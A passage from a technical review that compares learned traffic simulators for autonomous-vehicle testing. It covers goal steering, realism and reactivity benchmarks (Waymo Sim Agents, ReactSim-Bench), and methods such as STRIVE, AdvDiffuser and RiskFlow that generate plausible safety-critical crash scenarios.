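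The same method also prevented overlaps between agents. A single correction to the finished scene removed the overlaps but left unrealistic layouts, while correcting the scene at every generation step gave better ones. The medium-sized model's realism score for generating whole scenes rose from 0.516 to 0.558, slightly above that of the large model without constraints. Its likelihood score for collisions, which had caused much of its earlier shortfall, rose to 0.841.

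Steering improved realism here because the goal was a behavior that occurs in recorded traffic but that the model produced too rarely. Instructing a vehicle to cut in at 8 m moves the scene away from ordinary driving, so it is unlikely to improve realism.

SceneDiffuser's results for unusual requests are weaker. To make such a request, a developer, or a language model working from a written description, lists a few points that an agent must pass through, as for the motorcyclist who cuts in. Jiang and colleagues tried four such lists on 25 scenes each. In only 40 of the 100 scenes did the new agents behave as intended without overlapping anything. The model has to find a path between the fixed points through existing traffic, and that path may not exist.

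### Prompts for autoregressive models

For an autoregressive model, Bayes' rule applies to each token:

p(xₜ | past, c, g) ∝ p(xₜ | past, c) · p(g | xₜ, past, c)

The last factor is the probability that the scenario will still meet the goal if the agent makes this move now. Suppose a car has a 5% chance of starting to move over in the next half second. If it starts, it completes a cut-in half the time. If it does not, it still has a 10% chance of cutting in later. The probability of a cut-in is therefore 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12. Given that a cut-in will happen, the probability that the car starts now is 0.025 / 0.12, or about 21%, which is about four times the original 5%.

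A model trained only on ordinary driving does not provide that last factor, and discrete tokens have no gradient to follow. The usual remedy is to train the model with the goal as an input. ProSim, a closed-loop simulator published in 2024, lets users prompt individual agents with numbers, categories or text, while agents without a prompt drive as usual.

Rules that apply at every moment are much easier to enforce. The simulator can give zero probability to any token that would take a car off the road, and the car then obeys the rule exactly. But the car may reach a position where every permitted token is bad, because the rule applies only to the next token.

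### What each family makes easy

Diffusion models are the easiest to steer towards a goal nobody had thought of before training, because the developer can add a new loss without changing the network. However, sampling is slow and the step size needs tuning. Lu and colleagues argue that each new behaviour typically requires redesigning the guidance, and that too much guidance makes paths unrealistic.

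With a variational autoencoder, a developer can similarly search the latent space, adjusting the latent until the decoded scenario meets the goal. Zhong and colleagues tried this with TrafficSim, Uber's autoencoder simulator. For the speed limit, the search reduced the violation from 0.737 to 0.042, compared with 0.019 for CTG. The realism deviation was 1.444, about four times CTG's, but it was already 1.362 without the search. Most of the difference therefore comes from the underlying traffic model, which Zhong and colleagues had to train themselves as a baseline. For the destination goal, the search reduced the violation from 7.733 to 2.414 but raised the share of failed agents from 46% to 53%.

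Autoregressive models are well suited to prompts and rules applied step by step, but they are harder to steer towards goals that concern a whole rollout. Reinforcement learning can train a model towards such a goal, as SMART-R1 does with the realism score, but each new goal requires another round of training.

Adversarial networks can be trained with conditions as inputs, such as the requested length of a cut-in in RC-GAN, and they generate a scenario in a single pass. Steering them towards a new goal requires a search over the random input. This search has no learned probability to keep it near ordinary driving, and it cannot find scenarios that the generator cannot produce because of mode collapse.

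### Scenarios written as scripts

A developer can also have a language model write the scenario as a program instead of sampling it from a traffic model. The program is usually written in Scenic, a programming language for driving scenarios that runs in simulators such as CARLA. The gap in the cut-in is a parameter in the script, so it can be set to exactly 8 m. This approach suits tests that a regulation describes in words.

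In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the approach on 123 scenario descriptions, of which 52 come from UN vehicle regulations, 47 from the US road safety agency's accident data and 24 from a CARLA competition. Their system first splits a description into the road layout, the ego vehicle's behaviour, the other road users and the conditions for starting and ending. It then writes the code for each part in turn, using similar code from a library as an example and everything written so far as input.

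With Gemini 3 Flash as the language model, 76.4% of the scripts ran. People compared the working scripts with the descriptions and scored the match at 76.1% on average, for an overall accuracy of 58.2%. Two earlier methods with the same language model reached about 11%. The match was 91% for roads but only 58% for road users and other objects, which matter most in a cut-in. Each script took nearly four minutes to write. The method also depends heavily on the language model, since none of the five open models tested produced working scripts more than 2% of the time.

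A script meets its goal, but no p(x | c) keeps the result close to real traffic. The language model chooses the situation from general knowledge, and the script typically moves agents with programmed behaviours, such as following a lane. *TrafficAlign* (Tu, Niu and Zhang, 2026) found that language models used this way produce scenarios that are too similar to each other and do not match the real traffic of particular places.

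Their remedy is to fine-tune a small language model on descriptions of real traffic. They collected 261 driving videos from six regions, including New York City, Yellowstone and Switzerland, and had a multimodal model describe one frame every 15 s. An automatic check discarded frames without traffic and sent incomplete descriptions back for revision. Scripts made from the fine-tuned model's descriptions caused collisions in 85% to 93% of tests, averaged over three driving models, compared with 82.5% for ChatScene, an earlier script-writing method. A high collision rate shows that the scenarios are hard, but it is weak evidence of how closely they match real traffic. The evidence for a closer match to each region is a qualitative comparison. Because a single frame shows where road users are but not how they move, the multimodal model has to guess the behaviour it describes.

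## How realistic the scenarios are and whether the traffic reacts

A generator can place a car exactly where a developer wants it but move it in a way no driver would. It can also produce realistic traffic that doesn't react when the ego vehicle, driven by the software under test, departs from the recorded drive. Waymo's Sim Agents benchmark measures how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded driving. Reactivity, meaning how sensibly simulated agents respond when the ego vehicle departs from the recording, had no benchmark of its own until 2026.

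### Three versions of one score

Waymo changed the realism meta-metric every year from 2023 to 2025, so scores should be compared only within one version. Lin and colleagues list SMART at 0.6587 under the 2023 rules and 0.7591 under the 2024 rules. Versatile Behavior Diffusion scored 0.6342 and 0.7200, respectively. The gap between the two models under the 2024 rules is 0.039, but comparing the diffusion model's 2023 score with SMART's 2024 score would give a gap of 0.125, over three times as large.

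For 2025, Waymo added a traffic-light feature and limited the time-to-collision feature to vehicles. Waymo has kept the leaderboard open in 2026 without a formal challenge, and it still uses this version.

Research teams handle the change in scoring rules differently. *RLFTSim* scores every model with the 2025 weights and gives older models a perfect likelihood of 1 on traffic lights, which nobody had measured for them. If a model's true likelihood were 0.9, this would raise its total by 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, as much as the 2025 gap between SMART without fine-tuning (0.7814) and DecompGAIL (0.7864). *TerraZero* (2026), a driving policy trained without human demonstrations, avoids the problem by reporting its 2023 and 2024 results separately.

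Lu and colleagues present a ranking of several families as the 2025 leaderboard, but it appears to mix versions of the leaderboard. Their row for Versatile Behavior Diffusion is identical to the one Lin and colleagues give for 2024. SceneDiffuser's 0.7030 is also a 2024 score, and the 0.6988 for TrafficBots V1.5 probably is too, since its report dates from that year.

The 2024 version is therefore the best place to compare the families. The three middle columns are the metric's feature groups:

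| Model | Family | Motion | Interaction | Map | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives | | 0.557 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.8330 |
| UniMM, best version | autoregressive | 0.491 | 0.810 | 0.873 | 0.7684 |
| SMART, 7 million parameters | autoregressive | 0.476 | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.7591 |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | diffusion | 0.417 | 0.782 | 0.814 | 0.7200 |
| SceneDiffuser | diffusion | 0.430 | 0.768 | 0.776 | 0.7030 |
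| TrafficBots V1.5 | autoencoder | 0.430 | 0.711 | 0.836 | 0.6988 |
| Constant velocity | | 0.225 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.3985 |

The constant-velocity row may follow the 2025 rules, since SceneDiffuser reported 0.381 for this baseline in 2024. SMART fine-tuned with CAT-K scored 0.7702, slightly above UniMM.

On a scale where constant velocity is 0% and recorded drives are 100%, TrafficBots V1.5 reaches 69%, Versatile Behavior Diffusion 74%, SMART 83% and UniMM 85%. Raw scores make weak simulators look better. For example, *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* reports that its rule-based simulator reaches 86.9% of the best learned model's performance, but the figure is about 72% when measured from the constant-velocity baseline.

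The model families lose points on different groups of metrics. The 2025 group weights (0.20, 0.45 and 0.35) also reproduce the 2024 totals, so they can be used to split each model's gap to SMART by group. The autoencoder trails by 0.060, of which 0.042 comes from interaction. SceneDiffuser trails by 0.056, of which 0.031 comes from the map features. Versatile Behavior Diffusion trails by 0.039, and only 0.010 of this comes from interaction, which fits the argument that denoising all agents together keeps them consistent. But that model generated each 8 s future in one go, while SMART ran step by step.

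Under the 2025 rules, nearly all the leading published entries are based on SMART. They include DecompGAIL, which adds an adversarial discriminator, and the reinforcement-learning systems RLFTSim and SMART-R1. No plain adversarial network has a published score near theirs.

### Model family or training method

The table compares complete systems, which differ in training as well as in family. Lin and colleagues separated some of these differences. They started from a model with 2,048 possible movements per half second, essentially SMART's design, and varied two things. One was the training input, which was either the exact recorded past or a slightly wrong past of the kind the model would produce in simulation. The other was a continuous correction, with which the network adjusts the chosen movement instead of using it as it stands. The scores come from 150 validation scenes:

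| Model | Trained on exact recordings | Trained on slightly wrong pasts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed movements only | 0.6666 | 0.7591 |
| Fixed movements with correction | 0.7361 | 0.7674 |

Changing the training input raised the fixed-movement model's score by 0.0925, more than twice the gap between SMART and Versatile Behavior Diffusion. Tokenized models get this benefit automatically. When both models trained on the changed input, the correction raised the score by only 0.0083.

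The first attempt to extend this training to models that plan 4 s ahead failed. At each step, Lin and colleagues replaced the recorded movement with whichever of the model's options best fitted the next 4 s of the recording. A car that was going to cut in would therefore already be drifting sideways in the training input, and the model learned to predict the cut-in from that drift, which is absent in simulation. A model with six options scored 0.7376 this way, below the 0.7409 it had reached when trained on exact recordings. Choosing each option by its fit to only the next half second raised the score to 0.7624.

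On the full test set, the fixed-movement version scored 0.7621, the six-option version 0.7628 and the best version 0.7684. These models, each with only about 4 million parameters, represent movement in very different ways, yet their scores differ by at most 0.0063.

This confirms that the discrete vocabulary matters less than the training data, but the experiment did not include diffusion models or autoencoders, so it does not show how they compare. Other families can also train on their own output. TrafficSim, an autoencoder, did so in 2021, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge it as a model for their method. Nobody has yet run the same controlled experiment on a diffusion simulator. Training time may be one reason, since a model normally has to run repeatedly to produce its own training inputs. Training the best version of UniMM took about 46 hours, or 16 with a shortcut that uses the fixed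 movements instead of running the network.

### An ego vehicle that leaves the script

Entrants to the Sim Agents challenge simulate the ego vehicle as well as the traffic, so a simulator can do well by accurately predicting its own ego vehicle's behavior. Independent driving software might behave differently, for example by not braking when the traffic model predicts it will.

In *ReactSim-Bench*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) took control of the ego vehicle away from the simulator. They started from nuPlan recordings in which other vehicles were close enough to interact with the ego vehicle. A diffusion-based planner generated 16 alternative ego paths for each scene, with its navigation input removed and its randomness increased to vary the driving. Automatic filters discarded paths that stayed too close to the recording, left the road, broke physical limits, involved too little interaction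 or drove into stationary or slow vehicles. People checked the rest and kept at most one path per scene.

The resulting set contains 2,636 scenarios, each 8 s long. In 937, the ego vehicle follows roughly its recorded route at a different speed. In 900 it shifts sideways, for example by changing lane, and in 799 it heads in another direction. When the other road users repeated their recorded movements, at least one collided with the ego vehicle in 83% of scenarios.

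The team retrained six models on the same nuPlan data and let each one update its plans twice a second. The main measure is the average number of agents per scenario that cause a collision with the ego vehicle, for instance by hitting it with their front bumper. It leaves out collisions in which the agent was stationary or the ego vehicle hit it from behind. An approach is risky if the agent would hit the ego vehicle within 0.5 s at current speeds. At the cut-in's closing speed of 5 m/s, that means a gap under 2.5 m.

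| Traffic model | Collisions, ego vehicle departs from recording | Risky approaches, same test | Collisions, simulator also drives ego vehicle | Average distance from recorded paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.983 | 1.538 | | |
| CTG | 0.620 | 0.948 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| Versatile Behavior Diffusion | 0.228 | 0.471 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.146 | 0.582 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
| SMART with CAT-K | 0.143 | 0.403 | 0.0095 | 0.80 m |
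| SMART | 0.142 | 0.398 | 0.0125 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.141 | 0.417 | 0.0099 | 0.83 m |

All the learned models react to some extent, since each collides less than replay does. The three autoregressive models, SMART, SMART with CAT-K and TrajTok, do best in both tests, but their advantage shrinks when the ego vehicle is independent. When SMART controlled every road user, it had less than a sixth as many collisions as Versatile Behavior Diffusion. With an independent ego vehicle, it had a little over three fifths as many. Between the two tests, SMART's collision count rose elevenfold and the diffusion model's nearly threefold.

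The ranking of the models also changes in part when the simulator does not drive the ego vehicle. CAT-K improves SMART's realism but not its reactions, though the differences are tiny in absolute terms. Across the whole test set, CAT-K has 25 collisions to SMART's 33 when the simulator drives the ego vehicle, and about 376 to 374 when it does not. The rank of MTR, an ordinary motion forecasting model, changes more. MTR strays furthest from the recorded paths, but it has almost as few collisions with an independent ego vehicle as SMART. Its agents still come dangerously close more often than those of any other learned model except CTG.

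Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to imitation training, which rewards a model for matching recordings closely. The model learns what drivers did around the recorded ego vehicle, so an ego vehicle on a new path creates situations that were rare in its training. In one example, the ego vehicle joins a main road from a ramp earlier than in the recording. With CAT-K, the car behind slows, but not enough. With CTG, it stays close to its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle. With TrajTok, it brakes in time.

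The elevenfold rise reflects more than lost reactivity. The team selected ego paths that provoke conflicts, whereas a simulator that drives the ego vehicle itself can choose an easier path. The selected paths are also fixed, so the ego vehicle never brakes in response to the agents, and they have to prevent every collision. Real driving software would help avoid collisions. The study did not measure how many of these collisions human drivers would have avoided, although the people who checked the paths kept only conflicts that seemed avoidable.

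CTG's result is weak evidence about diffusion because the benchmark may not have tested the original denoising model. The published settings describe the CTG used here as a "ResNet-18 BC policy", where BC stands for behaviour cloning. Versatile Behavior Diffusion is the better representative because it used its original 50 denoising steps. It also had the most physically plausible motion, with only 0.01% of its movements exceeding an acceleration limit of 6 m/s², compared with 9.7% for SMART and 3.2% for TrajTok. Its built-in vehicle model rules out most impossible movements. A test in which driving software brakes for a car with an impossible acceleration is not realistic.

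Reactive traffic can also change how driving software scores. Lin and colleagues used UniMM to control the traffic in 100 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simulator with its own ego drivers. UniMM's traffic was 14% faster than traffic that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, and it sometimes overtook. Collisions rose from 3% to 6% of scenarios for a rule-based ego driver, and from 10% to 16% for one trained by reinforcement learning. With so few scenarios these differences could be chance, but they are what one would expect if rule-based traffic gives way too easily.

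### How often agents should replan

The two kinds of test favor opposite replanning rates. On Waymo's benchmark, earlier studies found that simulators scored better when they replanned less than once every two seconds. When one model controls every vehicle, replanning gives it no new information, because the ego vehicle moves as the model already predicted.

Frequent updates are valuable when the ego vehicle moves independently of the simulator, because the simulated traffic can't react to it until the next update. For example, if the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² just after the simulator has planned, a car following at the same initial speed will not slow down in response until the simulator plans again. After half a second, the gap has shrunk by 0.75 m and the following car is 3 m/s faster than the ego vehicle. After a full second, the gap has shrunk by 3 m and the difference is 6 m/s.

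In ReactSim-Bench, replanning more than once a second generally reduced collisions. The benefit varied between models, and some did worse at the shortest intervals because their errors accumulated. A developer therefore cannot assume that the update rate that gave a model its best realism score is also the best for avoiding collisions. This affects diffusion models most, because each new plan takes them several denoising steps.

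### Behaviour that the score misses

The realism score and the collision rate can rank two simulators in opposite orders. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a small driving policy mostly without recordings. Copies of the policy drove all the vehicles in a simulator and earned +1 for reaching a destination and −1 for colliding or leaving the road. Training took 20 billion simulated steps, or about 63 years of driving. A penalty kept the policy close to a second network trained on 30 minutes of human driving, to discourage driving styles that work but that no human uses.

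| Driving policy | Realism score | Collisions when it drives everyone | At-fault collisions as ego vehicle in replayed traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | 0.680 | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes of human data | 0.725 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| SMART with CAT-K, all Waymo training data | 0.755 | 6.1% | 1.6% |

Cornelisse and colleagues conclude that resembling recorded drivers does not make a policy safe or competent. The table supports this, although their policy receives each agent's recorded destination and SMART does not. The simulator's road rules may also be a poor fit for SMART, which left the road in 53.5% of cases when it controlled every agent but in only 1.1% when it controlled only the ego vehicle. The realism scores are comparable only with each other, since the same SMART checkpoint scores higher on Waymo's own server.

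The lower realism scores of self-play also reflect a real difference in driving. Policies trained by self-play alone finished their routes in 38 steps on average, while those also trained with human data took 64. Self-play alone put cars an average of 13.3 m ahead of or behind their recorded positions, compared with 5.6 m when human data was added. That error matters to a tester who wants ordinary traffic, but one who wants agents that respond competently to strange driving may prefer the self-play policy.

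Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, argue that recordings can mislead the models trained on them, because a recording contains only what the ego vehicle's sensors could detect. If a car ahead brakes for an obstacle beyond the sensors' range, the data show no cause for the stop, and the model learns to stop for no reason.

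CRAFT leaves the simulator unchanged and adds a network that rates its proposed movements. The network was trained on 32 rollouts from each of 15,000 recorded scenes, with hand-written rules used to label six faults: collisions, unexplained stops, disobeying signals, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and jittering. At each step, CRAFT multiplies the probability of a movement by e^(2R), where R is its rating between 0 and 1. If the simulator gives braking a probability of 0.6 and driving on 0.4, and the network rates them 0.2 and 0.9, the products are 0.90 and 2.42. Rescaling these to sum to 1 lowers the probability of braking to 27%.

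The team applied CRAFT to SMART with CAT-K and counted faults among all moving agents, not just those that Waymo scores:

| Measure | Recorded drives | Without CRAFT | With CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | | 0.7647 | 0.7189 |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with off-road driving | 14.4% | 19.5% | 16.6% |
| Scenes with a signal violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
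| Average distance from recorded path | | 3.88 m | 3.55 m |
| Same, closest of 32 rollouts | | 1.99 m | 3.34 m |

CRAFT moves all three fault rates closer to those of recorded traffic, but the realism score falls. Wang and colleagues attribute the fall to the simulator no longer copying flawed recordings. In their example, a car slows in the recording and disappears from view after about 4 s. Without CRAFT, the simulator copies the slowing, stops the car in the middle of an empty road and scores 0.6120. With CRAFT, the simulator keeps the car moving at a steady speed and scores 0.5103.

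The last two rows of the table suggest another cause. Without CRAFT, the best of 32 rollouts is about half as far from the recording as the average one. With CRAFT, the best is nearly as far as the average, so the rollouts must be much alike. The realism score should fall when variety is lost, because testers are looking for unusual behaviour. The fault rates are also not a fully independent check on CRAFT, because its rating network was trained on labels for the same faults. It is therefore unclear how much of the lost realism the simulator should have kept. CRAFT also raises the simulator's reported computing time from 2 ms to 77 ms.

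Likelihood scores can also be misleading in long simulations. When Xiao and colleagues used likelihood to score the number of agents entering a scene, simulations in which nobody entered scored best. They attribute this to how likelihoods behave when most counts are zero, and they switched to a divergence between whole distributions.

### What the results support for each family

The evidence is strongest for autoregressive models, which lead on realism and, when the ego vehicle is controlled independently, have the fewest collisions among the models tested. The UniMM results make it likely that much of this lead comes from training on past trajectories that contain small errors, so other model families could probably close some of the gap by training the same way.

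Most of the evidence on diffusion models comes from designs that need a lot of computation to replan. SceneDiffuser's amortised method refines its plan at every step, which should suit an unpredictable ego vehicle, but ReactSim-Bench did not include it. Versatile Behavior Diffusion's collision figure of 0.228 comes from one model at one replanning rate, so it may not apply to SceneDiffuser's method.

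There are fewer results for autoencoders, and they are older. TrafficBots V1.5 scores lowest of the learned models in the 2024 table, largely because of its interaction score, but it was not fine-tuned as later autoregressive models were. The reactivity test included no autoencoders, so TrafficSim, which was trained in closed loop, has never been tested with the same unexpected ego vehicles as SMART.

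The only evidence for adversarial training comes from adding it to an autoregressive model, where DecompGAIL shows that a discriminator can raise realism slightly. Advocates of adversarial training would expect larger benefits with an independent ego vehicle, because a discriminator can score an agent's driving in situations that have no recorded response. Comparing SMART with and without DecompGAIL's fine-tuning on ReactSim-Bench could test this directly.

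## Generating dangerous scenarios without making them absurd

The traffic models compared so far imitate ordinary driving, so competent software can easily handle most of their rollouts. Testers also need safety-critical scenarios, which contain a collision or near miss or are likely to lead to one. The easiest way to generate them is to choose one agent, called the adversary, and reward it for hitting the ego vehicle. Without further limits, this produces cars that swerve across a junction to ram the ego vehicle from the side. Hardly any driver would cause such a crash and no software could avoid it, so it provides no evidence about the software's safety.

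A useful scenario must be hard for the software, plausible as driving and possible to survive. Recorded traffic contains almost no crashes, so a generator that stays close to the recordings rarely causes one, but moving away from them makes its traffic less believable.

### Searching for a crash

STRIVE, which Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder. The autoencoder resembles TrafficSim's, with one latent per agent, and its decoder outputs accelerations that a vehicle model turns into paths. The search starts from a recorded 8 s scene from nuScenes, keeps the first 2 s and changes the remaining 6 s:

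1. The encoder turns the recorded future of every agent into latents.
2. The decoder turns the latents into traffic, and the planner under test drives through it.
3. The search adjusts the ego vehicle's latent until the decoded ego path matches what the planner did. This gives a stand-in for the planner that has gradients, even if the planner itself is a black box.
4. The search changes the other agents' latents to bring one of them closer to the stand-in, then returns to step 2.

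Penalties in step 4 keep the latents probable and close to the recording, and stop the agents from hitting each other. The search relaxes these penalties for the agent most likely to crash. Suppose one car comes within 2 m of the ego vehicle and another within 5 m. Considering only those two moments, the cars' weights in the collision term are proportional to e⁻² and e⁻⁵, or 0.95 and 0.05 after normalization. The weights in the penalty on improbable latents are reversed, 0.05 and 0.95, so the near car may drive strangely while the other has to drive normally. Rempe and colleagues relaxed the penalties because the traffic model had never trained on a collision, and a strong penalty on every agent made crashes hard to generate.

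STRIVE then runs a second search to check whether the crash was avoidable. It keeps the other agents on their new paths and looks for an ego path that avoids a collision and is still probable under the traffic model. If it finds none, it discards the scenario.

Rempe and colleagues started with 1,200 scenes and kept fewer than 500 that seemed likely to yield a useful collision. STRIVE made a rule-based planner crash in 27.4% of these, compared with 1.2% before it changed the scenes. The second search found a way to avoid 86.8% of these crashes, so about 24% of the attempts produced a usable scenario. An attempt with ten agents took 6 to 7 minutes, or roughly 25 to 30 minutes of computing per usable scenario.

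The STRIVE paper tests plausibility against a baseline that directly optimizes the acceleration of one chosen car. With the ego vehicle replaying its recorded path, STRIVE's adversaries averaged 0.98 m/s² of acceleration, compared with 2.00 m/s² for the baseline. They left the drivable area 10.8% of the time rather than 16.5%, and their paths were closer to the nearest real one (0.72 m rather than 0.97 m). The difference was even larger for probability under STRIVE's own traffic model, but that measure is not independent because the search uses the same model.

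Within each run, STRIVE's planner reacts to the traffic but the traffic follows fixed paths. If a developer changes the planner, the old scenario may no longer contain a conflict, and the search has to start again.

### Guiding a diffusion model into conflict

*Safe-Sim*, by Chang, Pittaluga and colleagues, lets the adversary keep adjusting during the test. Its diffusion model replans in closed loop, and guidance pushes the adversary's samples towards the ego vehicle. The same model controls all the other agents, which also react, but without the guidance terms that encourage a collision.

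One of these terms rewards a short time to collision t and a short distance d at the projected moment of impact:

exp( −t² / 2λₜ − d² / 2λ_d )

The constants λₜ and λ_d set how quickly the reward fades. On a direct collision course, with d = 0 and λₜ = 2, a time to collision of 3 s gives a reward of 0.11, and 1 s gives 0.78. Another term controls the relative speed, so a user can choose a gentler or harsher conflict. Two more terms keep agents near their routes and apart from each other.

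Safe-Sim also lets the user choose the type of collision. Hand-written rules find where the two cars' lanes cross and propose an acceleration and a sideways offset that should lead to, for example, a side impact. The sampler then adds noise to this proposal and removes the noise under guidance, much as SceneDiffuser edits a recording. The more noise it adds, the more the crash resembles recorded driving. Chang and colleagues tested Safe-Sim with several planners on nuScenes and nuPlan, and report that it is more realistic and controllable than earlier adversarial methods.

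*AdvDiffuser* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2024) replaces the hand-written loss with a small network that estimates a plan's collision reward, which is lower when the other agents crash into each other. The latent diffusion model generates ordinary driving and stays fixed. Only the reward network needs more training for a new planner, and collision rates rose against every new planner within 90 steps of interaction.

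The team tested five methods on nuScenes against a rule-based planner. AdvSim searches directly over the cars' actions, and Adv-RL trains an adversary by reinforcement learning. The divergence compares the traffic's motion with recorded motion, so lower is better:

| Method | Planner collides | Divergence | Other vehicles that hit each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 8.45% | 0.0014 | 0.00% |
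| AdvSim | 18.54% | 0.0348 | 0.94% |
| STRIVE | 10.33% | 0.0264 | 0.43% |
| Adv-RL | 10.56% | 0.0748 | 5.21% |
| AdvDiffuser | 11.03% | 0.0249 | 0.27% |

Of the four methods that seek crashes, AdvSim causes the most and AdvDiffuser has the most natural traffic. But AdvDiffuser's collision rate is only 2.6 percentage points higher than plain replay's, and many of the replay collisions probably occur because replayed cars cannot react. AdvDiffuser's clearer advantage is speed, as it runs at more than 10 Hz, while STRIVE and AdvSim must rerun the planner in every round of their search and are too slow for real-time tests.

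### Starting from the crash

*Adv-BMT* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) avoids the search by choosing the crash first. Its generator picks a moment, an angle of impact and a speed, places a new car in contact with the ego vehicle, and generates the car's motion backwards to the start of the scene.

The model is an autoregressive transformer with 1,089 motion tokens, each combining an acceleration and a turning rate held for half a second. It trains on recordings played forward and backward. Suppose the adversary hits the ego vehicle at 15 m/s and the model draws a token for braking at 4 m/s². Half a second earlier, the adversary was travelling at 15 + 4 × 0.5 = 17 m/s, and it covered 16 × 0.5 = 8 m before the impact. The next token extends the path further back. The ego vehicle and the rest of the traffic keep their recorded movements.

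On 500 Waymo scenes, every attempt ended in a crash, compared with 53.4% for STRIVE. This follows from the design, which starts from the crash and keeps the ego vehicle on its recorded path. The added adversary also hit other traffic in 39.1% of cases, compared with 35.8% for STRIVE. Its speeds diverged more from recorded ones (0.142 compared with 0.117), and its accelerations about equally (0.435 and 0.432). Letting the other traffic react to the adversary reduced these extra collisions only to 37.3% and raised both divergences.

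The model's realism scores are a stronger reason for doubt, because Adv-BMT creates its adversaries by generating backwards. On 400 Waymo scenes under the 2024 rules, the model scored 0.753 when generating forwards and 0.554 when generating backwards. The likelihood score for collisions fell from 0.951 to 0.521, and the one for off-road driving fell from 0.934 to 0.564.

Liu and colleagues filter the results with two rules, rejecting cars that barely move and wait for the ego vehicle to arrive, and cars that turn by more than 0.8 radians per metre. That limit allows a turning radius as small as 1.25 m, while an ordinary car needs about 5 m, so the second rule removes only gross errors. Neither rule excludes scenarios in which the ego vehicle could not have escaped. Generation is fast, at 1.02 s per scenario according to the main text and 0.74 s according to the appendix.

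### Turning ordinary scenes into dangerous ones

Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation*, object to using an adversary because real road users do not try to crash. Their system, developed at the self-driving company Waabi, learns from examples of dangerous events instead. The team found about 500 abrupt cut-ins, hard braking events and similar incidents in its driving logs. It then added roughly 10,000 simulated scenarios in which a scripted car cuts in or brakes hard among traffic controlled by a learned model.

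A conditional variational autoencoder first learns latents for ordinary and dangerous scenes together. The team then freezes it and uses flow matching to train a second model, the flow, to move latents from the ordinary range to the dangerous one. If an ordinary latent is 0.2 and a dangerous one is 1.4, the flow learns a velocity of 1.2 along the line between them. Stopping halfway gives 0.8, which decodes to a milder scenario. The flow starts from a scene that could realistically follow from the given past, rather than from noise as in flow matching for ordinary traffic.

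The goal is near misses, which the team defines as a time to collision below 3 s between the ego vehicle and the car ahead. On held-out real dangerous scenes, about 100 of them, the results were:

| Method | Near misses | Agents that collide | Speed divergence | Acceleration divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 22.9% | 0.7% | 0.245 | 0.101 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 0.277 | 0.151 |
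| Conditional Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 0.262 | 0.131 |

The flow produces more near misses than STRIVE, with fewer collisions and more natural motion, although STRIVE does better on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The divergences are measured against real dangerous driving, which is a fairer comparison than everyday traffic. The headline figure, that 45.8% of the flow's scenarios have a shortest time to collision below 3 s, is weakened by the reported median of 2.19 s, which should put more than half of them below 3 s. Perhaps the median leaves out scenarios in which nothing approaches.

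A near miss by this definition can also be mild. In the running cut-in example, a 14 m gap closing at 5 m/s gives a time to collision of 2.8 s, which counts as a near miss, but the ego vehicle can avoid the collision by braking at 0.9 m/s².

In a separate experiment, Gong and colleagues varied the share of real examples used to train the flow. The near-miss rate was 39.5% with only simulated examples, 35.4% with only real ones, and 58.3% with mixtures containing 40% or 60% real examples. Simulated examples therefore help when combined with real ones.

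### Faster generation

*RiskFlow* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2026) generates each plan with one network call instead of repeated denoising. Its network learns the average velocity over the whole path from noise to a plan, so it can cover that path in one step. RiskFlow then selects the few agents with the shortest times to collision and adjusts their accelerations and turning rates in 30 guidance updates, which push these agents towards other vehicles while keeping them on the road.

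On 100 nuScenes scenes, with five steered agents and a new plan every half second, RiskFlow took 0.81 minutes per scene. The diffusion simulators CTG, CCDiff and CTG++ took 1.66, 3.75 and 18.16 minutes. RiskFlow makes one network call per plan and CTG makes 100, but RiskFlow is only about twice as fast, so guidance and simulation probably take up most of its remaining time. Reducing the number of denoising steps further would save little time.

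RiskFlow's collision rate of 46% counts any scene in which any two agents collide. With guidance switched off, the same model produced collisions in 49% of scenes, and the unguided rate was higher for every number of steered agents that the team tried. Much of the 46% therefore reflects ordinary errors of the traffic model. The team's case for guidance rests on a comparison with a version that only kept cars on the road. Adding the push towards conflict raised the rate from 44% to 46%, a difference of two scenes.

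The gains in plausibility are better supported. The distance between simulated and recorded accelerations and jerks was 7.69 for RiskFlow, compared with 11.08 for a diffusion version that used the same guidance. RiskFlow's agents also spent slightly less of their time off the road, 0.89% compared with 1.02%.

### Which results can be compared

STRIVE appears as a baseline in four of these studies, which makes it possible to see how much the test itself affects the numbers. In the table, STRIVE's result in the same test is in brackets:

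| System | Ego vehicle | Event counted | Rate | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIVE, own test | rule-based planner | planner hits a vehicle | 27.4% | not directly comparable |
| AdvDiffuser | rule-based planner | planner collides | 11.0% (10.3%) | divergence 0.025 (0.026) |
| Adv-BMT | recorded path | adversary hits ego vehicle | 100% (53.4%) | speed divergence 0.142 (0.117) |
| Conditional Flow-VAE | moved by the generator | time to collision under 3 s | 45.8% (30.2%) | speed divergence 0.262 (0.277) |
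| RiskFlow | moved by the generator | any two agents collide | 46% (about 53%) | realism score 0.74 (0.32) |

The figure of 53% for STRIVE in the last row is worked back from the normalised scores that Li and colleagues published.

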